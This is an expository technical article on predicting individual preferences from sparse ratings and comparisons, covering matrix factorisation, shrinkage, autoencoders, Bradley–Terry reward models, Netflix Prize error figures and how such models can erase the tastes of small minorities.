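# Inferring individual human preferences from sparse feedback, and whether minority values survive

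## The problem of filling in a person's preferences from a few ratings

Preference inference from sparse feedback is the task of predicting how a person would judge many things from their judgments of only a few. Film services and online shops do it to decide what to recommend, and they usually use other people's ratings to do so. If two customers agree about the films they have both seen, one customer's opinion of another film is evidence about the other's. AI safety researchers care about the same task because an AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. Nobody can write out such an account in full, so the system has to infer it from the person's behaviour or feedback, which researchers call value learning.

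Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that any goal simple enough to write down omits dimensions that people care about, and that a powerful system pursuing the written goal may push the omitted ones to extremes. One alternative is to train the system much like an image classifier, by having people label some outcomes as good and others as bad and letting the system generalise. Soares noted that the labelled examples may carry no information about a dimension that matters, so the system needs some way to notice the gap and ask about it. Soares was writing about human values in general. Learning a single person's preferences leaves more of these gaps, because one person supplies so few labels.

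*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates value identification, which finds the values relevant to a decision, from value system estimation, which works out a person's priorities among them from decisions, texts or conversations. Filling in missing ratings is closer to estimation, but a star rating is a preference, and a model could predict someone's ratings very well and still miss what the person values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) annotated 94 alignment papers and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place.

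Whether a method of this kind is useful for value learning depends on how much better it predicts a person's answers than the average person's answer would, and on whose answers it predicts worst. The second matters because a system that acts on inferred values will also serve those people worst.

### Why the table is mostly empty

The data form a table with a row for each person, or user, and a column for each item, such as a film, a chatbot's answer or a moral question. Each cell holds that person's rating of that item, if there is one. Netflix released the best-known table of this kind for the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* (Koren and Bell) reports that it has over 480,000 users and 17,770 films, with 99% of the cells empty. The average user had rated 208 films, but *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Salakhutdinov and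 Mnih, 2007) notes that some had rated fewer than five and others more than 10,000.

Feedback on language models is even sparser. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers who used the tool regularly exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200 of them (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, roughly one rating for every two developers. They had little reason to interrupt their work to rate answers. Comparing two answers takes more effort than rating one, because the person has to read both. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two chatbots, with 25 labelled comparisons for each user in the training data and 12 for each new user.

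A data set can be enormous and still hold almost nothing about any one person. Liang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) call recommendation a "small-data" problem for this reason in *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*. People also choose what to rate, so the ratings are not a random sample. A film's average rating covers only the people who wanted to see it and then rated it.

### Matrix factorisation

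A latent-factor model describes each person by a few hidden numbers, which it learns from everyone's data together. Matrix factorisation is the standard example. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write the predicted rating of item i by user u as

r = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i·p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how far this user's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b_i is the same for the item. In their illustration, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than that, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 stars below average. The estimate for Joe and *Titanic*, before considering Joe's taste, is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

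The last term accounts for taste. The vector q_i records how much of each factor the item has, and p_u records how much this user likes each factor. Their inner product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The number of entries in each vector is the model's rank. No one specifies the factors in advance. Some turn out to resemble a scale from comedy to drama, and others have no obvious meaning.

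Training finds all these numbers at once, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ (r_ui − μ − b_u − b_i − q_i·p_u)² + λ [ Σ_u (‖p_u‖² + b_u²) + Σ_i (‖q_i‖² + b_i²) ]

The first sum covers only the filled cells. Singular value decomposition, the classical way to factor a table, needs every cell, so early systems filled the gaps with guesses, which could distort the data badly. The second part penalizes large numbers. Without it, a model with many factors can match the few known ratings closely but predict the rest badly. Engineers choose the penalty's strength, λ, by testing several values on ratings kept out of training.

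Solving for all the vectors at once is difficult because the unknowns are multiplied by each other. But once the item vectors are fixed, finding one person's vector is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. This is roughly the situation when a newcomer joins an established service, because other people's ratings have already determined the item vectors and only p_u is unknown.

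### A worked example

Suppose each rating is measured as a deviation from the item's mean, so that +2 means two points above the mean, and the user's own bias b_u is zero. The model has two factors, and the three items A, B and D have vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). A user rates A at +2 and B at −1.

With no penalty the solution can be read off the ratings. A involves only the first factor, so the first entry of p is 2. B involves only the second, so the second entry is −1. For D the model predicts 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = +3. This user has never seen D. The prediction rests on other people, whose ratings showed that D appeals to those who like A and dislike B. (On a five-star scale +3 could run off the end. Salakhutdinov and Mnih squeeze the inner product through a logistic curve to keep predictions in range.)

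With the penalty λ set to 1, the user's vector must minimise (2 − p₁)² + (−1 − p₂)² + p₁² + p₂². The penalty halves both entries, giving p = (1, −0.5), and lowers the prediction for D to +1.5. This pull of a person's estimated tastes towards the average is called shrinkage, and it is strongest when that person has given little data.

The last part of that definition depends on how often the formula counts the penalty. The loss above counts it once per person, as Salakhutdinov and Mnih do. Someone who rates n items just like A, all at +2, then gets a first entry of 2n/(n + 1), which is 1 after one rating and 1.8 after nine. Koren and colleagues put the penalty inside the sum over ratings, so it grows with every rating and the same person's first entry stays at 1. In the two-rating example, their version gives the person the vector (⅔, −⅓) and a predicted rating of +1 for D. Koren and Bell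 also describe a simpler way to estimate the user bias, which divides the sum of a user's deviations from the expected ratings by 10 plus the number of ratings. A user who always gives one star more than expected gets a bias of 0.17 after two ratings and 0.95 after 208.

Pulling estimates of people's tastes towards the average can reduce the error caused by noisy ratings. Salakhutdinov and Mnih show that the right λ is the variance of the noise in ratings divided by the variance of tastes in the population, so a penalty of 1 is right when the two variances are equal. Suppose both are 1, tastes follow a bell curve, and each person rates A once. Taking the ratings at face value gives a mean squared error of 1 in the first entry of p. Halving them gives p₁²/4 + 1/4, which averages 0.5 over the population, half the error without shrinkage.

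The method does not improve predictions for everybody. The error given by the formula grows with a person's distance from the average, and beyond a distance of √3, about 1.73, it exceeds 1, the error from using the raw ratings alone. About 8% of people lie that far out, including a user whose true first entry is 2, and their raw ratings would have given better predictions. The method lowers total error as intended, but it makes predictions worse for people with unusual tastes.

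### Three reasons for a bad prediction

This user also loves another item, E, at +3, for a reason that neither factor captures. E's vector is (0, 0), so its inner product with any user vector is zero and the model predicts E's average rating for every user. For this user, that prediction is three points too low. A person might get such a prediction in any of three ways, which call for different remedies.

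The first explanation is too little data. If the user had rated only A, with the penalty at 1, p would be (1, 0) and the prediction for D would be +1, well below the +3 that this person would really give. This can happen even if the person is not unusual. A rating of B at −1 would raise the prediction to +1.5, and more ratings of items like A and B would bring it closer to +3. Salakhutdinov and Mnih found that, in the Netflix data, the basic model did practically no better than each film's average for users with fewer than five ratings.

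Suppose instead that a few dozen other people love E for the same reason as this user. A third factor could represent that reason, with E becoming (0, 0, 1) and everyone in the group getting a large third entry. But if the model is limited to two factors, training uses them for the differences that account for most of the ratings. A few dozen people account for few of the ratings, so a limit on rank can remove their shared preference from the model. Even if this user rated a hundred more items like A and B, the prediction for E would not change. The remedy is to add a factor or give the group's ratings more weight in the loss.

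Adding another factor does not help with a taste that nobody else shares, either. The model learns where an item stands on a factor from the ratings of people who care about that factor. If only one person cares, the items that person has not yet rated have no ratings to learn from, and their entries on that factor stay at zero. The model can store the fact that this user loved E once the user has reported it, but it cannot use that fact to predict the user's rating of the next item of the same sort. That takes information from outside the table, such as a description of the items or the person's own explanation. Koren and colleagues call the use of item descriptions content filtering, and note that it also copes better with newcomers.

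Here, a minority user is someone whose preferences differ systematically from most people's, whether as a member of a small group or alone. Someone who differs alone is also called idiosyncratic. Having given little data is a separate problem, though the same person can have both. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice because they all produce predictions close to the average. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes a user as a minority user if the majority's choice matches the user's own on less than half of the comparisons. This test identifies people who disagree with the majority broadly, but it would miss someone who disagrees on only one issue.

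### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a person's data into a short code and reconstructs or predicts answers from it. Sedhain, Menon and colleagues (2015), in *AutoRec*, gave the basic version for ratings:

h(r) = f(W·g(V·r + m) + b)

The input r is a user's row of the table. The matrix V squeezes it down to a few numbers, g bends those numbers through a curve, and the result is the code. W then expands the code into a predicted rating for every item, f can bend the output, and m and b are constants. Training minimises the squared error on the observed ratings only, plus a penalty on V and W. (Their other version, which predicted better, feeds in an item's column of ratings instead, but then the code describes the item and not the person.)

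A simplified autoencoder can reproduce the worked example exactly. Unrated items enter as 0, f and g are identity functions, V selects the ratings of A and B, and the rows of W are the item vectors. The code is then (2, −1), and the output is +3 for D and 0 for E. A full autoencoder has a nonlinear g, so the effect of a high rating for A can depend on whether the person likes or dislikes B, which an inner product cannot express.

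Matrix factorisation also stores a vector for each user, while an autoencoder uses a shared encoder to compute a code from whatever ratings the person has given. *Towards Amortized Ranking-Critical Training for Collaborative Filtering* (2019) points out that the autoencoder's size therefore does not grow with the number of users. A new user gets a code immediately, but the encoder may represent someone with rare tastes poorly if it was trained mostly on ratings from people with common tastes.

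Liang and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean and a variance for each entry of the code, in effect a best guess and its uncertainty. An extra term in the loss pulls the code towards a standard bell curve centred on zero. This is shrinkage again, with a weight β in place of λ. They found the textbook setting of β = 1 too strong, and lowering it improved their recommendations. They also show that matrix factorisation is the special case with a linear decoder and bell-curve noise. None of this solves the problem with E, because the decoder's output for E also depends on what other people's ratings reveal about it.

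### Comparisons in place of ratings

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two answers is better. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses, from sports rankings to AI. In the model, each item has a score, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

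A reward model scores an AI system's outputs by how much a person would prefer them. Developers train it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. A standard reward model pools everyone's choices and learns one score for each output, while a personalized one also takes the user as an input.

If the matrix factorisation formula gives the score, the difference between the scores of A and B is (b_A − b_B) + (q_A − q_B)·p_u, because the overall average and the user's bias cancel out. Xu and colleagues make the general point that scores of 101 and 100 for a pair of answers predict the same choice as scores of 1 and 0. This partly helps value learning, since a harsh rater and a generous one with the same tastes now look the same. But a comparison cannot show whether the person likes both answers or detests both.

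Shrinkage also moves predicted choices toward those of the average person. If A and D have the same average, the user in the example should choose D over A with probability σ(3 − 2), or 73%. After shrinkage, this falls to σ(1.5 − 1), or 62%, which is closer to the average person's 50%. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) applies a similar method to a person's weights on several ready-made reward scores. It starts everyone from the same prior, with equal expected weights, and uses the person's comparisons to move the estimate away from it. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the model cannot represent a person with p = (2, −1), who wants less of something that the score rewards, unless another score already rewards having less of it.

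The Bradley–Terry model also puts all items in a single order, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people do choose this way when different features catch their attention in different pairs. More importantly for minorities, the same survey reports that when people's preferences differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden mix of preferences, and rankings of three or more answers are necessary. For example, if 60% of votes favour A over B, everyone might lean slightly towards A, or 60% of people might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. With one anonymous vote from each person, the two populations produce identical data, but a model that assumes everyone leans slightly towards A contains no minority.

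### Measuring the error

Researchers usually measure error in predicted ratings with root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between held-out ratings and their predictions. RMSE is in the units of the rating scale, such as stars. Because the differences are squared, one miss of three points counts as much as nine misses of one point. For comparisons between two options, researchers mostly report accuracy, the share of choices the model predicts correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

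Neither number means much without a baseline for comparison. The simplest is the mean baseline, which predicts that a person will answer as people do on average. *Recovering Individual Emotional States from Sparse Ratings Using Collaborative Filtering* (Jolly, Farrens and colleagues, 2022) uses the mean of everyone else's ratings of the item. A stricter baseline also adds the user's bias b_u, because a model can beat the item's mean merely by learning that Joe is a harsh critic, which reveals little about Joe's values. Personal estimates do not always beat the mean baseline. In the bell-curve calculation above, with one rating each, predicting the average is better than the shrunken personal estimate for the 44% of people closest to the average.

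The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model can reach, given that people do not always repeat their own answers. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9, and they treat the gap between a shared model's accuracy and a person's consistency as the most that personalisation can improve accuracy. But how often a person repeats an answer can understate the ceiling. If someone picks the same one of two options nine times in ten, the best possible model is right 90% of the time, yet two of that person's answers agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

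The last choice is whether to average errors over ratings or over people. Suppose one user has 90 held-out ratings, each predicted with an error of 0.5, and another has 10, each with an error of 2. The RMSE is 0.79 if all the ratings are pooled, but 1.25 if it is calculated for each person and then averaged. Pooling is the convention in machine learning, and Jolly and colleagues, who average by person, observe that it tends to make models look better. Comparisons sometimes mix the two conventions. In the Chatbot Arena results of Xu and colleagues, two of the rival methods have pooled scores and the others have scores averaged over users. The choice of test data also affects how much light raters count. Netflix gave them a larger share of its test set than of its training data, whereas Salakhutdinov and Mnih complain that many researchers removed people with few ratings, which removed the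 hardest cases.

Averaging error over people still does not protect a minority. If a model has an error of 0.5 for 99 users and 2 for one user, its average error is 0.515, so it ranks above a model with an error of 0.52 for all 100. Only the errors for individual users show this difference, which is why Dong and colleagues report accuracy for each user as well as on average.

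## Film ratings: how accurate the predictions became

The first large public test of these methods was the Netflix Prize. In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, published about 100 million star ratings. It offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions had an RMSE at least 10% below that of its own recommender, Cinematch. Cinematch scored 0.9525 stars, so the target was 0.8572. A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567 in July 2009. Another team, The Ensemble, got the same score but lost because it submitted its predictions 20 minutes later. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) recounts this history and collects the scores of many methods.

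The held-out ratings were harder to predict than a random sample would have been. Netflix held back each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for customers who had rated little, so light raters made up a larger share than they would have in a random sample. It then split these ratings at random into a probe set that contestants could see, a quiz set used for a public leaderboard, and a test set used to decide the prize. Because the split was random, scores on the three sets are roughly comparable.

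### How much of the gain was taste

*The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) reports the error of each part of the winning team's newer work. Together with the scores from Feuerverger and colleagues, these figures show how much each kind of information improved the predictions.

| Prediction | RMSE in stars | Scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | 1.1296 | probe |
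| Each viewer's average | 1.0688 | probe |
| Each film's average | 1.0540 | quiz |
| Viewer and film averages together | 0.9841 | probe |
| The same, with averages and rating scales that change over time | 0.9555 | quiz |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | quiz |
| Time-dependent averages plus the number of films the viewer rated that day | 0.9278 | quiz |
| Factor model with 20 factors | 0.8914 | quiz |
| Best single factor model (2,000 factors) | 0.8762 | quiz |
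| Winning blend of many models | 0.8554 | quiz |

The winners' error was 19% lower than that of the mean baseline, which predicts each film's average rating. About half of that improvement came from better averages, which accounted for how generously each viewer rates, how good each film is, and how both drift over time. Another 40% came from the best factor model, and the last 10% came from blending it with hundreds of other predictors. Cinematch, a commercial system, was barely more accurate than a model with no information about individual tastes.

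The division depends somewhat on whether the averages take into account how many films a person rated that day. Including this count lowers the error of the averages from 0.9555 to 0.9278, a surprisingly large gain for something with no obvious connection to taste. Koren suspects that people who rate many films at once are mostly recalling films they saw long ago, and that those who loved a film remember and rate it while those who disliked it have forgotten it. In a model with 200 factors, the count lowers the error only from 0.8814 to 0.8777, because the factors already indicate who would like the film. The count is thus partly a stand-in for taste, so 0.9555 is the fairer baseline. The winners' improvement over that baseline is 10%.

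The 10% improvement matters more than its size suggests, because averages alone put films in the same order for everyone, and only the factors allow the model to predict that two people will choose differently. The typical size of the adjustments for taste can be estimated from the mean squared error, which falls from 0.913 with averages to 0.732 for the winners. If the adjustments are neither too large nor too small on average, their variance is the difference, 0.181, so they typically moved a prediction up or down by about 0.43 stars, the square root of that variance. The winners' predictions were still typically off by about 0.86 stars.

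Koren and colleagues plotted films by their first two factors. One runs from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the other runs from mainstream films to quirky independent ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* appear next to each other, although they have little in common apart from being admired films by famous directors. A model with only these two factors would have to adjust any given viewer's predicted ratings for both films by almost the same amount, but a third factor separates them.

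The first 20 factors provide most of the improvement, reducing the error from 0.9555 with averages alone to 0.8914. Another 180 factors reduce it only to 0.8814. Predicting rare tastes probably requires the later factors, which reduce the overall error very little.

### What autoencoders added

AutoRec, the autoencoder from the previous section, at first looked like a clear advance. Sedhain and colleagues trained it on a random 90% of the Netflix ratings and predicted the rest with an error of 0.823, against 0.844 for matrix factorisation with biases. On 10 million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run for research, AutoRec's error was 0.782 and matrix factorisation's was 0.803. Without the nonlinear step in its encoder, AutoRec's error on a smaller MovieLens set rose from 0.831 to 0.872, worse than matrix factorisation.

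These figures are not comparable with the contest's, because the random split has more ratings from heavy raters and does not require predicting later ratings from earlier ones. Even plain matrix factorisation had an error below 0.857 on it. Under contest conditions, the neural networks of the time did slightly worse than factor models. Koren's best restricted Boltzmann machine, an older relative of the autoencoder, had an error of 0.8928. Liang and colleagues' variational autoencoder cannot be included in this comparison, because they measured how well it ranked items rather than its error in stars.

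AutoRec's good results also come from the version that encodes films. The version that encodes people, the one relevant to value learning, had an error of 0.867 on the 10 million MovieLens ratings, 8% higher than matrix factorisation. Sedhain and colleagues attribute this to films having many more ratings than people do on average, and to the number of ratings per person varying widely.

Even the advantage of the film version may have come from a weak baseline. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) carefully set up ordinary matrix factorisation on the MovieLens set of 10 million ratings. It beat the matrix factorisation results reported over the previous five years, as well as the reported result of every new method. AutoRec's 0.782 dates from that period. Sedhain and colleagues had tuned their baseline, but they tried only six penalty strengths, each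 at least ten times the one before.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) found the same habit in work on choosing a short list of items to recommend. Researchers tuned their own methods and neglected the ones they compared them with. Neural collaborative filtering, which many later papers treated as a strong baseline, was often no better than fairly simple older techniques. Getting good results from simple methods takes a lot of work, and Rendle and colleagues point out that on the Netflix data it took a whole community, with a million dollars at stake. A small lead over a baseline that one team tuned only briefly is therefore weak evidence that a new model captures people's tastes better.

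### How close this is to the ceiling

Some of the winners' remaining error must be noise in the ratings. Feuerverger and colleagues judge that the 10% target was close to the best attainable on the Netflix data. Researchers cannot determine how much of the error is noise from these data, which include only one rating for each viewer and film. They would need people to rate the same films twice.

Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise with a standard deviation of s stars. No model can then have an error below s, and two ratings of the same film by the same person will differ by √2·s (as a root mean square). For 0.857 to be the floor, a study of repeat ratings would have to find that people differ from their own earlier ratings by 1.21 stars. If they changed every rating by exactly one star, the floor would be only 0.71. People seem unlikely to be that inconsistent,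 so the remaining error probably includes some real taste that the models could not work out from such a sparse table. The winners may have come close to the limit for this data set while still being some way from the limit set by people's consistency.

What counts as noise also depends on the purpose. Koren found that the ratings a customer gives on a single day tend to cluster around one value. He suggests that the cause may be the customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. His model fits a separate bias for each customer and day so that these passing effects do not distort its estimate of the customer's lasting tastes. If a system is meant to learn what one person values, ratings by that person's spouse can bias its estimate as well as make it less precise.

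### Viewers who have rated little

A single figure for the whole data set hides large differences between viewers. *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail* (Sharma and Karypis, 2019) divided viewers into four equal groups by how many ratings each had given, and measured the error of matrix factorisation for each group. It used a larger MovieLens set of 21 million ratings and 8 million ratings from the film site Flixster.

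| Viewers | MovieLens RMSE | Share of MovieLens test ratings | Flixster RMSE | Share of Flixster test ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with fewest ratings | 1.174 | 3% | 1.292 | 1% |
| Second quarter | 0.975 | 5% | 1.177 | 1% |
| Third quarter | 0.853 | 14% | 0.974 | 4% |
| Quarter with most ratings | 0.767 | 78% | 0.853 | 94% |

The pooled error on MovieLens is 0.806, well below the error for either of the two groups with the fewest ratings. Averaging the four groups' errors instead gives 0.94. On Flixster, half of viewers supply about 2% of the test ratings, so a model could become much worse for them without visibly changing the pooled score.

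Too little data is probably only part of the explanation, since people who rate few films may also be harder to predict by any method. Sharma and Karypis do not give the error of the film averages for each group, so it is unclear whether the personal model was more accurate than those averages for the quarter of users with the fewest ratings. Salakhutdinov and Mnih's finding for Netflix users with fewer than five ratings suggests that it was no better for some of them.

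Sharma and Karypis found that adding factors to their model reduced the error for viewers with many ratings but increased it for viewers with few, because a handful of ratings is too little data to estimate many factors. One of their remedies was to train several models with different numbers of factors and use the best one for each group of viewers. On MovieLens, the best number was 100 for the viewers with the most ratings, 30 and 15 for the middle groups, and 1 for those with the fewest. This lowered the error for the group with the fewest ratings from 1.174 to 1.083.

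The models have no separate terms for viewer and film averages, so a single factor probably represents mainly how good each film is and how generously each viewer rates. If so, the best prediction for someone who had rated few films was close to the average person's answer. This is a problem for people with few ratings and a rare taste, because representing that taste requires an additional factor, and additional factors make predictions worse for people with few ratings.

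Predictions are even worse for films with few ratings. For the least-rated quarter of MovieLens films, matrix factorisation at rank 100 had an error of 2.53 stars. On a scale that ends at five, guessing three stars every time would do better. Choosing the rank by group cut the error to 1.18 stars. Films that appeal to a small audience are likely to be among the least rated, so a viewer with minority tastes may get poor predictions for the films that matter most to them, even after rating hundreds of others. These figures don't show whether unusual viewers get worse predictions overall, because the viewers are grouped by how much they rated and not by what they liked.

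### How many ratings are enough

There is a mathematical result about when a sparse table can be filled in perfectly. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, consider a table with n rows and n columns whose rank is r (r no longer stands for a rating here). The vectors behind the table are random, in a precise sense. Someone sees s of its cells, at positions drawn uniformly at random, with no error in the values. If

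s ≥ C · n^(5/4) · r · log n

for a certain constant C, then with probability at least 1 − c/n³, where c is another constant, a practical algorithm recovers every missing cell exactly. When r is at most n^(1/5), the exponent 5/4 improves to 6/5.

The algorithm picks the table with the smallest nuclear norm among all those that agree with the known cells. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each factor is present. The algorithm uses this sum as a substitute for the number of factors because searching directly for the table with the fewest factors is far too slow for any table of realistic size.

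Recovery is possible because it takes far fewer numbers to specify a low-rank table than the table has cells. A table with n = 10,000 rows and columns and rank r = 10 has 100 million cells, but (2n − r)r = 199,900 numbers determine them all, about 20 for each row.

Low rank alone is not sufficient, though. Take a table that is zero everywhere except for a 1 in one corner. Its rank is 1, but someone who sees a random 90% of the cells will miss the corner one time in ten, and will then have no reason to suspect that it is there. Candès and Recht therefore also need the factors to be spread over many rows and columns. They measure this with a quantity called coherence:

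coherence = (n/r) · max over users i of ‖P e_i‖²

Here e_i is a vector with a 1 for user i and zeros for everyone else, and P projects it onto the r directions in which users' tastes vary. The squared length ‖P e_i‖² is large when one of these directions describes mostly user i. Coherence ranges from 1, when all users contribute equally to the directions, to n/r, when one direction describes a single user. The same calculation applies to the films, and the overall coherence is the larger of the two values.

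Suppose that m users share one direction of taste equally and nobody else has it. The squares of the direction's entries add up to 1, so each of these users has an entry of 1/√m, and ‖P e_i‖² is at least 1/m. If the other directions are spread evenly over all users, they add very little, so the coherence is about n/(rm). With n = 10,000 and r = 10, it is about 10 for a group of 100 people and 1,000 for one person. Groups of more than 1,000 barely raise it.

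For a table of this size, the general form of the theorem requires

s ≥ C · max(μ₁², √μ₀·μ₁, μ₀·n^(1/4)) · n · r · β log n

where μ₀ is the coherence, β is a number above 2 that sets the probability of failure, and μ₁ measures how far the factors concentrate on particular cells. If the group's taste is spread over all the films, μ₁² is about equal to μ₀. The three terms in the bracket are then about 10, 10 and 100 for the group of 100, and 1,000, 1,000 and 10,000 for the single person. The last term is the largest in both cases, so the required number of ratings grows in proportion to the coherence.

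The theorem does not specify C. With C = 1 and β = 2, it requires about 18 million ratings when the coherence is 1, 184 million for the group of 100, and 18 billion for the single person. The table has only 100 million cells, so with these values the theorem guarantees nothing once a group that small has a taste of its own. If that taste concerns only 100 of the films, the first term rises to about 1,000 and the requirement for the group of 100 rises another tenfold.

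These bounds are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a method could succeed with fewer ratings. Sharma and Karypis cite a later result in which the requirement grows only as n·r·log n. Small groups still face an obstacle, because the model needs a rating of a film from at least one member to learn how that film stands on the group's own factor. The Netflix data contains ratings for 1.2% of viewer-film pairs. If viewers had rated films at random, a group of 100 would have left about 30% of films unrated (0.988^100 ≈ 0.30), and a group of 1,000 would have left almost none. A person whose taste nobody else shared would have left 98.8% unrated.

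### Ratings that people choose to give

Real ratings violate every assumption of the theorem. They are noisy and only approximately low-rank. The most serious problem is that the films people rate are not a random sample. Feuerverger and colleagues report that almost half of all users rated *Miss Congeniality*, while one film got only three ratings. The 1,000 most-rated films, out of 17,770, account for 62.5% of the ratings.

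Sharma and Karypis tested what this unevenness does by itself. They built artificial tables with a rank of exactly 5 or 20, then revealed only the cells where real MovieLens or Flixster users had given ratings. Even though the tables were exactly low-rank, the predictions were still less accurate for films with few ratings.

Uneven numbers of ratings would be easier to correct for if ratings were at least missing at random, meaning that, given the known data, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Film ratings very probably fail this weaker condition too, because people avoid films they expect to dislike. Koren's models make use of this selection by treating the list of films a customer rated, including those whose ratings Netflix had withheld, as evidence of taste. If people chose which films to rate at random, that list would contain no information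 about what they like.

Missing ratings can also lead a model to make bad recommendations. Sharma and Karypis describe a problem known as folding. If children never rate horror films, for example, nothing in the data keeps the children's vectors apart from those of the films, so the model may place them close together and recommend horror to a child.

A held-out test misses such mistakes because the held-out ratings come from the same choices about which films to watch and rate. Suppose that 10% of people would give a film five stars and the other 90% would give it two, so its true average is 2.3. If half of the first group watch and rate it but only 5% of the second do, the average of the recorded ratings is 3.6. A test on other recorded ratings would confirm 3.6 as the right average, although most people would dislike the film. The Netflix winners' error of 0.857 likewise applies only to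 films that customers had decided to rate. Finding the error for the rest would require asking people to watch and rate films picked at random.

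## Viewers with unusual tastes in film and music recommenders

People with unusual tastes can get bad predictions even when no ratings are missing. Suppose eight users rate four items (2, 2, 0, 0) and two users rate them (0, 0, 2, 2), where 2 means the user loves the item and 0 means indifference.

### How a model can erase a small group's taste

The table has two factors, one for each group. A factor's singular value measures its strength. When m people all give 2 to the same k items and 0 to the others, their factor's singular value is 2√(mk), which is 8 for the majority and 4 for the minority. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared ratings, 64 + 16 = 80.

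A rank-1 model has only one factor, and its squared error is smallest when that factor is the majority's. The model then accounts for 80% of the sum of squared ratings and predicts the eight majority users' ratings perfectly, but it predicts 0 for everything the other two users like. Its RMSE over the whole table is only 0.63, although its predictions for those two users' favourites are each off by 2. A rank-2 model recovers both groups' ratings exactly.

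Starting from each item's average would correct the minority's predictions here, because one factor is then enough to distinguish two opposite groups. The problem returns with more groups. Suppose groups of eight, four and two people each love their own pair of items, and the correct prediction for each group's favourites is 2. One factor added to the item averages predicts 1.95 for the largest group's favourites, 1.66 for the middle group's and 0.39 for the smallest group's. The average rating of the smallest group's favourites is 0.29, so the personal model is hardly better for these two people than predicting the average.

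A penalty can remove the minority's tastes from the predictions even when the rank has no limit. Suppose the model for the ten-user table minimises half the squared error plus 4 times the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The solution subtracts 4 from each singular value, with a minimum of zero. The majority's singular value falls from 8 to 4, which halves the predictions for their favourites from 2 to 1. The minority's falls from 4 to 0, so the predictions for everything they like also fall to 0. Ordinary matrix factorisation gives the same result if the penalty weight λ is 4, the penalty counts each user and item once, and the model has no averages or biases.

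This is harsher than the shrinkage in the earlier worked example, which halved a user's tastes but left them in place. The item vectors were already known in that example, but here the model has to learn them too, and it drops any factor that reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty. A third member would bring the minority's singular value to 4.90, just enough for their factor to survive, and the model would predict 0.37 for their favourites. A small group can also make up for its size by rating many items. Two people who loved eight items instead of two would have a singular value of 8, and the model would treat them exactly like the majority.

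### Why it happens in real recommenders

Real tables contain many overlapping tastes, but the strongest factors still tend to describe popular items. Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, studied this in principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing a table to its strongest factors. Their data recorded how often 920 users of the music site LastFM had played 316 artists. Halving the model's error in reproducing the play counts took 36 factors on average for the most popular fifth of artists and 147 for the rest. As on the Netflix data, each added factor reduces total error by less, so someone who chose the number of factors by total error could easily stop before the model represented most artists.

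The same analysis found that some of the leading factors each describe just one of the most popular artists. Such a factor reproduces that artist's play counts almost perfectly by copying them, but it cannot predict who else would enjoy the artist because it contains no link to other music. It uses up part of the model's limited rank and captures little about anyone's taste.

Liu and colleagues prove that the two problems occur together in a simplified case. They assume that the number of users grows, that each unpopular item has at most a fixed number of fans, and that the popular items' factors grow stronger with the size of the table. If the model has as many factors as there are popular items, it ends up copying the known ratings of the popular items and predicting 0 for all the others.

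A minority's tastes can also be lost when ratings are missing. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) consider tables like the ten-user one, where a majority and a minority like entirely different items. If none of the minority's positive ratings are known, many tables of the lowest possible rank may fit the known ratings, but the one with the most zeros has a 0 for every item that the minority likes. In the ten-user table, only four of the 40 ratings record the minority's likes. If each rating has a 30% chance of being known, all four are missing about 24% of the time. Even if only three of the four are missing and every other rating is known, the solution with the most zeros still has 0 for those three. This is an extreme case of the high coherence that makes small groups hard to recover.

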